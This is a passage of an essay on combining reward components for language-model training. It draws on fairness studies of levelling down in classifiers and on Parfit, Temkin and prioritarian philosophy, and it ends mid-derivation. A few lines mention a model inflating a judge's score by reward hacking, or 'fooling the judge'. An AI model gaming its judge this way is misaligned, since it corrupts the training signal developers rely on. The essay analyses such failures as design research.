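Penalizing gaps between groups has often lowered the better-off group's results. The evidence comes from classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as patients who do or don't have a disease. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have long trained classifiers to perform equally well for different demographic groups, and some report results for each group separately. In many of these experiments, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. In some image-recognition experiments, both groups lost.

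### The cheapest way to close a gap

Suppose a program estimates each patient's probability of having a disease and flags everyone above a threshold. Its recall is the share of sick patients it flags. If recall is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, a developer can close the gap in two ways. Lowering B's threshold catches more of B's sick patients but causes more false alarms. Raising A's threshold avoids some false alarms but misses sick patients the program used to catch.

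If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 50% makes the fewest mistakes. A patient exactly at that threshold is equally likely to be sick or healthy, so flagging one more or one fewer such patient doesn't change the expected accuracy. Small moves in either direction are therefore almost free, and the cost grows roughly with the square of the change in recall. If A's recall falls by $x$ and B's rises by $y$, the developer who wants equal recall at the least cost in accuracy solves

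$$\min_{x,y}\; c_A x^2 + c_B y^2 \quad\text{with}\quad x+y=0.20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 0.20\,\frac{c_B}{c_A+c_B}$$

Each group's $c$ depends on its size and on how quickly its accuracy falls. Since $c$ is positive for both groups, the solution with the lowest total loss always lowers the better-off group. If $c$ is the same for both, A falls by 10 points and B rises by 10. If A is three times as large as B and otherwise similar, A falls by 5 points and B rises by 15.

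A minimum rate constraint avoids this loss because it requires every group's recall to reach a stated level without limiting the gap between groups. The table compares the options when moving any group 10 points loses the same amount of accuracy, counted as one unit.

| Requirement | Recall in A | Recall in B | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| Equal recall | 70% | 70% | 2 |
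| At least 70% in each group | 80% | 70% | 1 |
| At least 80% in each group | 80% | 80% | 4 |

Requiring equal recall helps B no more than requiring at least 70%, but it lowers accuracy twice as much and makes the program miss a tenth of A's sick patients who would otherwise have been caught. Someone has to decide what minimum is acceptable, though, and the developer still has to count false alarms, because a program that flags everyone has a recall of 100%.

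### When both groups lose

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested whether fairness methods make this kind of exchange in image recognition. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", and compared people the dataset labels as male with everyone else. They compared each of seven existing methods with a similar classifier trained without it, and averaged the results over 13 labels.

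All seven methods lowered accuracy in the less accurate group, and six also lowered it in the more accurate group. Results for recall were more mixed. The table shows five of the methods, and "worse" means the group that scores lower for a given label.

| Method | Accuracy, worse group | Recall, worse group | Recall, better group | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted training data | 89.5 → 89.1 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
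| Separate outputs for each group | 89.5 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Balanced synthetic images | 90.1 → 89.9 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the squared gap | 90.1 → 87.9 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| Blending images across groups | 91.4 → 86.4 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

Every method in the table narrowed the recall gap, but they affected the two groups very differently. Reweighting raised recall in the worse group and lowered it in the better group, while separate outputs raised it in both. Balanced synthetic images lowered the better group's recall by 3.5 points and left the worse group's unchanged, which is strict levelling down. The last two methods achieved the smallest gaps by greatly lowering recall in both groups.

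The squared-gap penalty is the most similar to the formulas used for reward components. It adds a multiple of $(a-b)^2$ to the training loss, where $a$ and $b$ are the average scores that the classifier gives to true cases in each group. The variance of two numbers is $(a-b)^2/4$, so this penalizes variance across groups. It widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 points to 6.6, because the better group's accuracy hardly changed while the worse group's fell.

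Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by how well large image classifiers fit their training data. Such a classifier labels almost every training image correctly, so its error is close to zero for both groups and a penalty has almost no gap to correct. The gap appears on new images, where the classifier makes more mistakes for one group than for the other. They split each group's expected error into noise in the labels, systematic error and $V$, the extra error from learning on a limited sample. The first two are near zero in this setting, which leaves

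$$\text{gap} \approx |V_A - V_B|$$

A penalty calculated on the training images doesn't measure errors on new images, so it can't reduce this gap by moving errors from one group to the other. But damaging the whole classifier can reduce the gap, because a classifier that guesses at random has the same recall in every group. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the penalty may simply add noise to the training updates, though they did not test this.

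They recommend judging a classifier by its worst group instead of by the gap. The corresponding training goal is minimax group fairness, which looks for the classifier $f$ that has the lowest error in its worst group:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\; P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

Lowering accuracy for the better-off group never improves this score. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) draws the same contrast in theory. Near-equality between groups can require a Pareto-inefficient classifier, meaning that another classifier would serve some group better and none worse. The minimax classifier constructed in the paper is Pareto-efficient.

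Zietlow and colleagues generated extra training images for whichever group currently had the lowest accuracy. With two groups, this raised the worse group's accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4% but widened the recall gap from 12.5 to 14.3 points. With four groups, split by gender and correct answer, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Adding synthetic images without targeting the worst group left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 61.8%. Better training data can therefore help everyone in some cases, but in others it helps the worst group while lowering overall accuracy.

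### Always choosing the smaller gap

Hu and Chen (2019) showed in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that a stricter fairness constraint can make people worse off even on the classifier's training data, so poor generalization isn't the only cause of such losses. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a positive decision, such as a loan.

Their classifier draws a straight boundary between the applicants it accepts and those it rejects. The fairness constraint sets a limit, ε, on how strongly an applicant's position relative to the boundary can be associated with group membership. Lowering ε gradually moves the boundary, but a decision changes only when the boundary passes an applicant. When it passes no one, a stricter limit makes the classifier fit the data less well without changing anyone's outcome.

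At some of those points, in the next change, one applicant loses a positive decision and nobody gains one. The stricter classifier is then worse for that applicant's group and for the developer, and no better for the other group. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the classifier with the stricter constraint violates the Pareto principle, which forbids preferring an option that is worse for some and better for none. They found examples in a standard census dataset, with men and women as the groups.

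The theorem implies that we can't treat a smaller gap as an improvement without checking what happened to each group, but not that every fairness constraint does harm. It also assumes that every positive decision is a benefit, which may be wrong for a loan the borrower cannot repay.

### What newer studies have found

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) suggests that, outside image recognition, gains for the unprivileged group often come with losses for the privileged group. It tested existing methods on a range of tasks and counted how often each one had a large, statistically significant effect. Depending on the method, the share of the privileged group that received a favourable decision fell in 31% to 63% of tasks, and the same share for the unprivileged group rose in 38% to 84%. Some of the privileged group's loss was a correction, because its rate of mistaken favourable decisions also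 fell in 22% to 56% of tasks. But its recall, the share of deserving people who received a favourable decision, fell in 25% to 63%.

Levelling down has also appeared in simulations of online advertising. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a platform had to show ads for opportunities such as jobs equally to different groups. When competition from other advertisers had a large effect on who saw these ads, the platform's best option was to show fewer to the better-off group, which benefited nobody. The levelling down disappeared when the platform also had to show as many of these ads in total as it had without the fairness rule. With the total fixed, as in Dalton's transfer principle, any ads one group loses must go to another.

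Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System as part of a legal settlement over discrimination in advertising. The "variance" is the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and those who see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads and found that it reduced this difference but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's compliance measures did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

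*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (January 2026) reported that adding a fairness penalty produced Pareto-inefficient classifiers in three classification tasks. It proposed searching for the fairest classifier only among the efficient ones. One way to find efficient classifiers is to minimize a weighted sum of the groups' losses, using different sets of positive weights.

### Lowering strong scores on purpose

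Researchers have also used a variance penalty to make classifiers more reliable under new conditions. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, trained on data from several environments, each collected under different conditions. Their method, V-REx, minimizes the total loss plus a penalty on the variance of the loss across the $m$ environments:

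$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, so lower is better. The objective has the same kind of turning point as the variance penalty on reward components. Because V-REx adds the losses instead of averaging them, the turning point is $m/(2\beta)$ below the average loss across environments. When an environment's loss is below that point, the objective improves if the classifier gets worse in that environment. With two environments ($m = 2$) and $\beta = 100$, one of the values examined, the turning point is only 0.01 below the average.

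Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method may increase the loss in the best environments, but argue that this can be necessary. Their main example uses coloured images of handwritten digits, which the classifier must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Because some labels are deliberately wrong, a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. One that uses only colour can be right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but the same rule is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

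| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize the average loss | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimize the worst environment's loss | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |

V-REx lowered training accuracy by about 16 points and raised test accuracy by over 51 points. Colour was more reliable in one training environment than in the other, so using it made the losses uneven, and the penalty pushed the classifier to ignore it. Minimizing the worst loss didn't help, because colour was useful in both training environments. The method was meant to lower the high training scores because they came from a shortcut. A developer might make the same argument for lowering a reward component's high scores when they come from fooling the judge.

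However, the benefit was fragile. Some of the results on coloured digits relied on settings that researchers had chosen using the test data. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings without looking at the test environment, V-REx scored within one point of ordinary training on each of four datasets from DomainBed, a test suite for this kind of method. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues argued that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and proposed a slightly different penalty.

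V-REx also treats an environment that the classifier has not yet learned the same as one where the answers are partly random. Randomness causes a higher loss that the classifier can't reduce, so it can equalize the losses only by doing worse in other environments. Krueger and colleagues note that the penalty can force "equally bad predictions everywhere". In their experiments, V-REx performed poorly when some environments were noisier than others.

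### Why equal treatment might matter anyway

A defender of equal recall can accept that closing a gap sometimes helps nobody and still object to the gap. Philosophers distinguish telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who object to the unjust treatment that produces it. A deontic egalitarian can treat equal recall as something an institution owes the people it classifies. A hospital that screens one group carefully and another carelessly wrongs the second group, even if no available change would improve its screening.

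This reply explains why a gap can be unjust, but it doesn't show that screening the first group carelessly too would be an adequate remedy. The distinction may also be too simple. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible egalitarian views are not straightforwardly telic or deontic, and that we first need to know how a particular inequality is bad.

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen rejects equality between groups as the test, arguing that levelling-down objections defeat equal shares of positive decisions, equal accuracy and equal proportions of false positives among errors. He thinks indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad because of the harm it causes. Unequal errors can still matter on this account, since the same mistake may do more harm to a person or group that is already vulnerable. But that is a reason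 to reduce the most harmful errors, which adding errors elsewhere doesn't do.

### From groups to reward components

The mathematics carries over directly to reward components, and requiring exact equality between groups is like letting β grow without limit. The image experiments show that training with a squared-gap penalty can lower every score, but their explanation depends on the classifier making almost no errors on its training data, which isn't the case for a language model still learning to meet its rubrics.

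The moral argument for equality between groups doesn't apply as easily to reward components, because only groups contain people. A patient can complain that a hospital screens others more carefully. If a model formats its answers better than it checks its facts, the errors harm the user, but the gap between the two scores isn't unfair to anyone.

A developer can raise a classifier's recall for one group immediately by changing that group's threshold, though this also produces more false alarms. A language model's accuracy has no such setting and has to improve through training, but the model can usually make its formatting worse at once. If the weak component is slow to improve, lowering the strong one may be the only quick way to reduce the gap. However, further training can improve the weak component without lowering the strong one, whereas moving a threshold doesn't make a classifier any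 better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

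## What is the levelling-down objection, and does it apply to scores that belong to no one?

The levelling-down objection is an argument against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing an inequality is always an improvement in at least one respect, even when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. Many people find this impossible to believe. Some defenders of equality reply that unfairness can be bad even when it harms no one. That reply doesn't work for reward components, because a format score can't be treated unfairly. The objection is therefore harder to answer for a reward formula than for a theory of justice, but also easier to avoid, because only the total reward affects training.

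### Equality and priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the objection. His *Equality or Priority?* (1991) starts from an example by Thomas Nagel, in which a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap could move the family to a city or a suburb. The handicapped child would get special treatment in the city, and the healthy child would flourish in the suburb. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the handicapped child would from the city. If well-being would be 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the handicapped child in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb, the suburb has the higher total. Nagel still thinks it is more urgent to help the handicapped child, though other considerations could outweigh this.

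There are two reasons for choosing the city. One is that the gap between the children would be 10 instead of 16. Telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, can give this reason. The other is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a gain of 1 for the handicapped child can outweigh a gain of 5 for the healthy one. Parfit calls this the Priority View, and philosophers call its supporters prioritarians.

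A prioritarian doesn't need to compare the children with each other. People at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, helping the handicapped child would be just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling. A prioritarian applies a concave function, which keeps rising but gets flatter, to each person's well-being and adds up the results.

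The two views disagree about strict levelling down, where the better-off lose and nobody gains. Suppose a disaster blinds everyone who can see and does nothing for those who are already blind. A telic egalitarian has to say that the world is now better in one way, because it is more equal. A prioritarian would say that it is not better in any way. Moving one eye from each sighted person to a blind person would be an exchange, since the blind person gains, and Parfit was inclined to accept it. He imagined a world where everyone is born a twin and one twin is always blind, and thought that a policy of transplanting one eye from the sighted twin to the blind twin at birth would be justified.

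Nearly all egalitarians value well-being as well as equality, so they would say that the harm of blinding people far outweighs the gain in equality. Critics who raise the levelling-down objection deny that there is any gain. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

### Can a change be better if it is better for no one?

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the objection gets much of its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. He thinks the Slogan is false and that it also explains much of the appeal of the Pareto principle.

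His main counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare well and sinners fare badly, as they deserve. In the second, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, yet most people think something about it is bad.

Another counterexample, which he takes from Parfit, concerns future generations. One generation can either use up natural resources and have children now, or save resources and have children a few years later. The children born later would be different people with better lives. The first policy is worse for nobody, because the children it produces would not otherwise have existed, and those who would have been born later never exist. Most people still think the first policy is worse.

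If either example works, an outcome can be bad in some respect without being bad for anyone, and unfairness could be bad in this way too. A defender of the Slogan might answer that injustice is always bad for someone, even if that person never notices. But then an egalitarian could say the same about inequality, and the Slogan would no longer count against egalitarianism. Temkin accepts the implication that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, although he would never choose it.

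He also uses an argument by Ingmar Persson to show that prioritarians face a similar problem. If a benefit of a fixed size could go to either a badly off person or a well-off one, prioritarians think it would be better for the badly off person to get it, although people benefit by the same amount either way. They therefore accept that the value of an outcome depends on more than how much it benefits people, so they can't reject egalitarianism simply because it implies this too.

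Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*. He argues that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood as good for people, but that equality of outcome can't. He also argues that the Slogan leaves open how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which gives prioritarians a possible answer to Persson.

Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, argues that the objection doesn't depend on the Slogan. Only some of the ideals that aren't about benefiting people tie value to individuals in a particular way. Someone who accepts this distinction could presumably keep desert, which concerns what each individual has done, and still reject equality, which concerns only how individuals compare. Parfit also found the objection more convincing than the general assumption behind the Slogan. The dispute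 is therefore about whether unfairness can be bad when no one is worse off because of it.

### Strong and moderate egalitarians

People who value both equality and well-being have to decide how to weigh them. In one world everyone is at 100, and in another half are at 100 and half are at 200. Parfit's Strong Egalitarians think inequality can make an outcome like the second worse overall, even though nobody loses. His Moderates think the gain always outweighs the inequality when nobody loses, but they can still object when somebody does. They might, for example, prefer everyone at 100 to a world where half are at 70 and half are at 200.

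A variance penalty can reproduce both of these Moderate judgements. The 100–200 world has a mean of 150 and a variance of 2,500, and the 70–200 world has a mean of 135 and a variance of 4,225. If β is between about 0.0083 and 0.02, the formula ranks equality at 100 below the 100–200 world and above the 70–200 world.

However, the same β leads to a different verdict when the gap is large enough. Parfit argued that when nobody loses, the gain in well-being and the loss of equality "roughly march in step", because inequality can grow only if the better-off gain. Whether this is true depends on how we measure inequality. In the table, half the population stays at 100 while the other half rises from 100 to the level shown.

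| Level of the better-off half | Gain in mean | Variance penalty, β = 0.01 | Half the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 150 | 225 | 75 |

The Gini form of welfare subtracts half the mean difference, which is always half the gain. The variance penalty grows with the square of the gap, so it equals the gain at 300 and exceeds it at 400. A developer who tested the penalty only on responses with small gaps could think it was Moderate when it was Strong. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance penalty is Moderate if β is at or below the limit derived earlier, and Strong if β is above it.

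### Equality only when someone benefits

Andrew Mason and others have defended another answer to the objection, conditional egalitarianism, which says roughly that equality has value in itself, but only if it benefits at least one person. Blinding the sighted benefits nobody, so the equality it produces has no value. Holtug (2007) argues in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* that this is not a plausible answer.

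One difficulty is that a tiny benefit is enough to meet the condition. Suppose a developer uses a variance penalty with β = 2 in training, but adds an exception under which a response always beats another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward before the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.280 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.320 |
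| C | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.313 |

The exception ranks A above B, because B is less safe and no more helpful. It doesn't apply to the other two pairs, so B beats C, and C beats A even though C has half A's safety score and is only 0.01 more helpful. These preferences also form a cycle, so no single score for each response can represent them.

Paretian egalitarians promote equality except where doing so conflicts with certain requirements of Pareto efficiency, so they never favour levelling down. They also hope to avoid leximin's extreme focus on the worst-off. In *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2004) show that, under widely accepted assumptions, some forms of this view are incoherent and the rest focus on the worst-off affected person just as exclusively as leximin does.

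They suggest that the view could survive if its supporters gave up an assumption called contraction consistency. Under this assumption, an option that is among the best in a large set is still among the best in any smaller set that contains it. A formula that gives each response a fixed number always satisfies this, because removing responses doesn't change the others' numbers. Normalizing each component within a group can violate it, because removing one response rescales the scores of those that remain.

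SoftMin avoids both levelling down and leximin's extreme focus on the lowest score. It isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because Paretian egalitarians put equality first wherever efficiency allows, while SoftMin can accept some inequality for a higher average. At k = 2, it ranks scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 above three scores of 0.5, although each response scores higher than the other on at least one component.

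The political philosopher John Rawls is often associated with giving the worst-off absolute priority. Parfit found that Rawls's work ranks two outcomes in three conflicting ways. In the equal outcome, two people are at the same level. In the unequal outcome, one stays at that level and the other is better off. In one passage Rawls prefers the equal outcome, which matches the ranking under a strong gap penalty. In a diagram he treats the two as equally good, which matches the ranking by the minimum. In another passage he implies that the unequal outcome is better, which matches leximin, and Parfit took this to be Rawls's real view.

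*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* (Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne) describes a range from utilitarianism, which gives the worse-off no priority, to leximin, which gives them absolute priority. Parfit thought absolute priority was hard to justify without some concern for equality. For reward components, absolute priority would make sense only if a response's usefulness depended entirely on its weakest component.

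### Having enough

Sufficientarians think what matters is whether people have enough. Harry Frankfurt argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects to the Priority View because it still favours the worse-off when everyone is doing very well. He imagines giving fine wine either to rich people in Beverly Hills or to even richer ones, and sees no reason to favour the less rich group. He would give priority only to people below a threshold, where compassion is appropriate.

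A reward formula of this kind can combine the average score with a penalty for falling short of a threshold $t$:

$$R = \bar x - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max(t-x_j,\,0)$$

Raising a score that is below the threshold adds $1+\lambda$ times as much reward as raising one above it by the same amount. For any positive λ, raising any score increases the reward. If a developer left out the average and kept only the penalty, all scores above the threshold would earn the same reward, so a model could lose any quality above that level without losing reward.

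Response X scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 on three components, and response Y scores 0.5 on each. At a threshold of 0.5, Y has no shortfall and X has an average shortfall of 0.1, so Y ranks above X once λ exceeds 2. At a threshold of 0.3, X's average shortfall falls to 0.033, and Y ranks above X only if λ exceeds 6.

Critics of sufficiency often ask where the threshold lies and why so much should depend on it. These questions can be easier to answer for components than for people. For example, a program has to run, and a medical answer has to state the dose correctly. But the threshold must apply to raw scores. If scores are normalized and the threshold is zero, some responses will fall below it however good the group is, unless all of them tie.

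The table matches each position with an aggregator and gives the effect of lowering a strong score when nothing else changes.

| Position | Aggregator | Effect of lowering a strong score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian | Mean minus a large penalty on gaps | Can raise the reward |
| Moderate egalitarian | Mean minus a gap penalty small enough to keep the formula monotone | Never raises the reward |
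| Conditional egalitarian | Gap penalty that applies only if some component gains | Never counts as better, but the ranking can be circular |
| Prioritarian | Sum of a concave curve applied to each score | Lowers the reward |
| Sufficientarian | Penalty for scores below a threshold | None above the threshold, unless the formula includes the mean |
| Absolute priority | Leximin | Lowers the rank, but matters only when all lower scores tie |

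### The same ranking can train a model differently

Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, questions how much the distinction between egalitarians and prioritarians matters. He separates people's reasons for ranking outcomes from the rankings themselves, and argues that some egalitarians and prioritarians may share the same ranking for different reasons.

SoftMin is an example of such a ranking. An egalitarian can write it as the mean minus a measure of inequality:

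$$\text{SoftMin}_k(z) = \bar z - \big[\bar z - \text{SoftMin}_k(z)\big]$$

The term in brackets is zero when all the scores are equal and positive otherwise. A prioritarian can instead add up a concave curve of each score:

$$V = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k z_j} = -e^{-k\,\text{SoftMin}_k(z)}$$

$V$ rises whenever SoftMin does, so the two formulas rank every pair of responses in the same order. If the highest score falls and nothing else changes, both totals fall. The inequality term in the egalitarian's formula improves, but the prioritarian's formula has no such term. For this ranking, whether levelling down is "better in one respect" therefore depends on which formula we use to express it.

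The two versions still train a model differently, because training depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose three responses to a prompt have SoftMin values of −1, 0 and 1 at k = 2.

| SoftMin | GRPO advantage from SoftMin | $V$ | GRPO advantage from $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.22 | −7.39 | −1.41 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −0.14 | 0.84 |

With SoftMin as the reward, training neither encourages nor discourages the middle response, whereas with $V$ it encourages that response about two thirds as strongly as the best one. Training on the prioritarian version therefore pushes the model strongly away from bad responses but only weakly from middling responses toward excellent ones.

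The versions also differ in what they reward across many responses. Suppose two models each score 1 on accuracy in half their responses and −1 in the other half, and do the same on warmth. The first model scores 1 on both qualities in half its responses and −1 on both in the rest. Every response from the second model scores 1 on one quality and −1 on the other.

At k = 2, SoftMin averages 0 for the first model and −0.66 for the second, but $V$ averages −3.76 for both, because it sums the components separately and each component has the same mix of scores in both models. A developer who used $V$ would therefore favour even responses over uneven ones with the same mean, but would give the model no overall incentive to combine its strengths in the same response.

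The philosopher John Broome proposed an example meant to show that egalitarians and prioritarians can't have the same preferences when outcomes are uncertain. Fleurbaey's paper examines this example closely. In training, the right choice depends on whether accuracy and warmth are useful only together, as in the earlier example of patients who need both. If each is useful separately, there may be no reason to prefer the first model.

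### Several qualities but only one user

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) make an argument against priority that helps explain why components differ from people. In their example, a person has an equal chance of developing a slight impairment or a very severe one. One treatment helps only if the impairment is slight, and the other only if it is severe. The person must choose before knowing which impairment they will have and, considering only their own interests, finds the two treatments equally good. A stranger who wants to help seems to have no reason to insist on the treatment for the severe impairment.

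Now imagine a large group where half will certainly develop the slight impairment and half the severe one. Many of us would think it more important to treat those with the severe impairment, even if the benefits were the same size as before. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that prioritarians can't explain this difference, because they give extra weight to the severe outcome in both cases. The difference depends on what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that a possible gain can make up for a possible loss only when both belong to the same person.

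*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) replies that giving priority to the worse-off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter concedes that the Priority View may disregard the unity of the individual, but argues that this doesn't clearly count against it as a view about distributive justice.

Most responses serve one user, so the components of a response's score are more like one person's benefits and losses than like different people. If an answer is a little less well organized but much more accurate, the same user gets both the loss and the gain. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, there is no moral reason to give the weaker component extra weight. Porter's reply doesn't supply one, because it concerns justice between people.

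Parfit's measure of well-being leads to the same conclusion. He assumes that each extra unit of well-being benefits a person equally, however well off they are. Without that assumption, giving priority to the worse-off might only reflect that the same resources usually help them more. A developer who could measure every component in units of benefit to the user could simply add the scores. In practice the scores use different units, and a concave curve roughly converts them into benefits.

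Whether the curve is right is then a factual question. Parfit notes that resources sometimes bring greater benefits to people who already have more, whereas prioritarians hold that helping the worse-off always matters more morally. For reward components, the claim that raising a lower score matters more is only factual, and it can be false, as when a program becomes useful only once it passes the last test.

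Parfit's example of a divided world can test whether there is a reason to prefer equality other than the harm inequality causes. Two populations live on separate continents and don't know about each other, so inequality between them can't cause envy, domination or any other harm. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Someone who prefers the second outcome must think that inequality is bad in itself or that the worse-off deserve priority.

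Now suppose 100 and 200 are the benefits one user gets from two qualities of a response, and neither quality affects the value of the other. The user gets 300 in total from the uneven response and 280 from the even one, so has no reason to prefer the even one. There can be good reasons for balance if the two qualities are useful only together, or if the score of 200 is suspicious. But if the qualities depend on each other, the user's benefits are no longer the ones we assumed, and a suspicious score is a reason to doubt that the scores are accurate.

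The deeper justifications for equality don't apply to reward components either. Hausman's *Equality versus Priority: A Misleading Distinction* (2015) argues that reducing inequalities in well-being matters because it serves a commitment to people's equal moral status. Philosophers disagree about who such judgements should cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* considers only human persons and calls the extension to other animals an important topic for future research. An accuracy score has neither moral status nor well-being, so these judgements would not cover it even if they covered animals.

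Temkin's example of the sinners has no real equivalent among reward components, because a component can't morally deserve a low score. The closest case is a judge's score inflated by reward hacking. Lowering that score to its correct level isn't levelling down, because the response itself gets no worse.

### When the scores belong to different people

Some reward components represent different people's interests. Suppose a model drafts agreements between landlords and tenants, and each side scores every draft from 0 to 1. A draft that the landlord scores at 0.9 and the tenant at 0.3 can be unfair to the tenant, and the landlord's satisfaction doesn't compensate the tenant. The moral arguments for equality and priority apply here, and a developer could reasonably prefer a draft that both sides score at 0.5, despite its lower average.

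Strict levelling down is still hard to defend. With a variance penalty at β = 2, lowering the landlord's score from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the reward from 0.420 to 0.425, even if the tenant's score stays at 0.3. An egalitarian could reply, as Temkin does, that the new draft is fairer in one respect. But the landlord could complain that the loss benefits nobody, and only a Strong Egalitarian would call the new draft better overall.

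Fairness between people also requires scores that measure their interests on a comparable scale. A demanding tenant may give 0.3 to a draft that serves tenants well, while an easygoing landlord gives 0.9 to one that serves landlords poorly. Group normalization doesn't solve this problem and can hide a real disadvantage. It sets each side's average score to zero for every prompt, so tenants who fare badly under every draft look no worse off than landlords who fare well under all of them. A prioritarian needs to know how well off people are in absolute terms, and normalization removes that information.

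Many rewards mix the two kinds of component. When a user asks for a text about a neighbour, for example, helpfulness represents the user's interests, while harmlessness may represent the neighbour's. If the answer contains a damaging lie, the user's satisfaction can't make up for the harm to the neighbour. But the neighbour's complaint is about the lie, and it would be just as strong if the user had gained nothing. A minimum standard for harmlessness deals with that complaint directly. A penalty on the gap between the two scores would also shrink if the answer became less helpful to the user but harmed the neighbour just as much.

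### Is the objection stronger for rewards?

When all the components serve one user, the objection to rewarding a pure loss is stronger than the levelling-down objection to telic egalitarianism. An egalitarian can reply that levelling down removes an unfairness between people, even if it is wrong for other reasons. A developer who rewards a model for making a safe answer less safe cannot give this reply, because the user is worse off and nobody is treated more fairly.

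Temkin can value equality without wanting to blind anyone because he also values other things and can weigh them against equality in each case. A reward formula has to include that weighing from the start. If the total reward rises when a strong score falls, training encourages lowering that score, and the developer's other values have no effect unless they are part of the reward or lead someone to intervene.

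But the objection is less restrictive for reward formulas than for moral theories. It challenges even Moderate Egalitarians, who agree that levelling down is always worse overall but say it is better in one respect. Some of their defenders suggest judging a moral theory only by its overall verdicts. Parfit (2012) rejects this, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better or worse. A reward formula doesn't have to explain what makes a response good. Training uses only the total, so a term that improves when a strong score falls does no harm as long as the total doesn't rise too. Any monotone formula meets this condition, including SoftMin and a variance penalty with a small enough β.

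The objection also doesn't settle how much loss in one component a developer should accept to improve another. Egalitarians and prioritarians can both approve of taking something from the better-off to help the worse-off, and the loss they accept depends on how much they care about equality or priority. When every component serves the same user, the acceptable loss should depend on how much that user gains from improving the weaker quality and loses from reducing the stronger one.

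## Which safeguards keep balance from being bought by lowering strong scores?

The most reliable safeguard is a monotone aggregator, such as SoftMin, a power mean, or a variance penalty with β at or below the limit derived earlier. It never directly rewards lowering strong scores without raising weak ones, and it adds almost no computation. Montero and colleagues tested SoftMin in training, but they set their variance penalties above the limit.

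A monotone formula can still give a higher total when a strong component loses a lot and a weak one gains a little, and it doesn't correct for errors in the scores. To address these problems, someone has to choose targets or constraints and run checks before and during training.

### Measure shortfalls from a fixed target

A developer might try to repair the variance penalty by penalizing only the scores below the response's average:

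$$R = \bar z - \beta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(\bar z - z_i,\,0)^2$$

This looks safe because high scores add nothing to the penalty. But raising a high score also raises the average, which leaves every weak score further below it. For a score above the average, the slope of the reward is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{M}\left[1 - 2\beta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(\bar z - z_i,\,0)\right]$$

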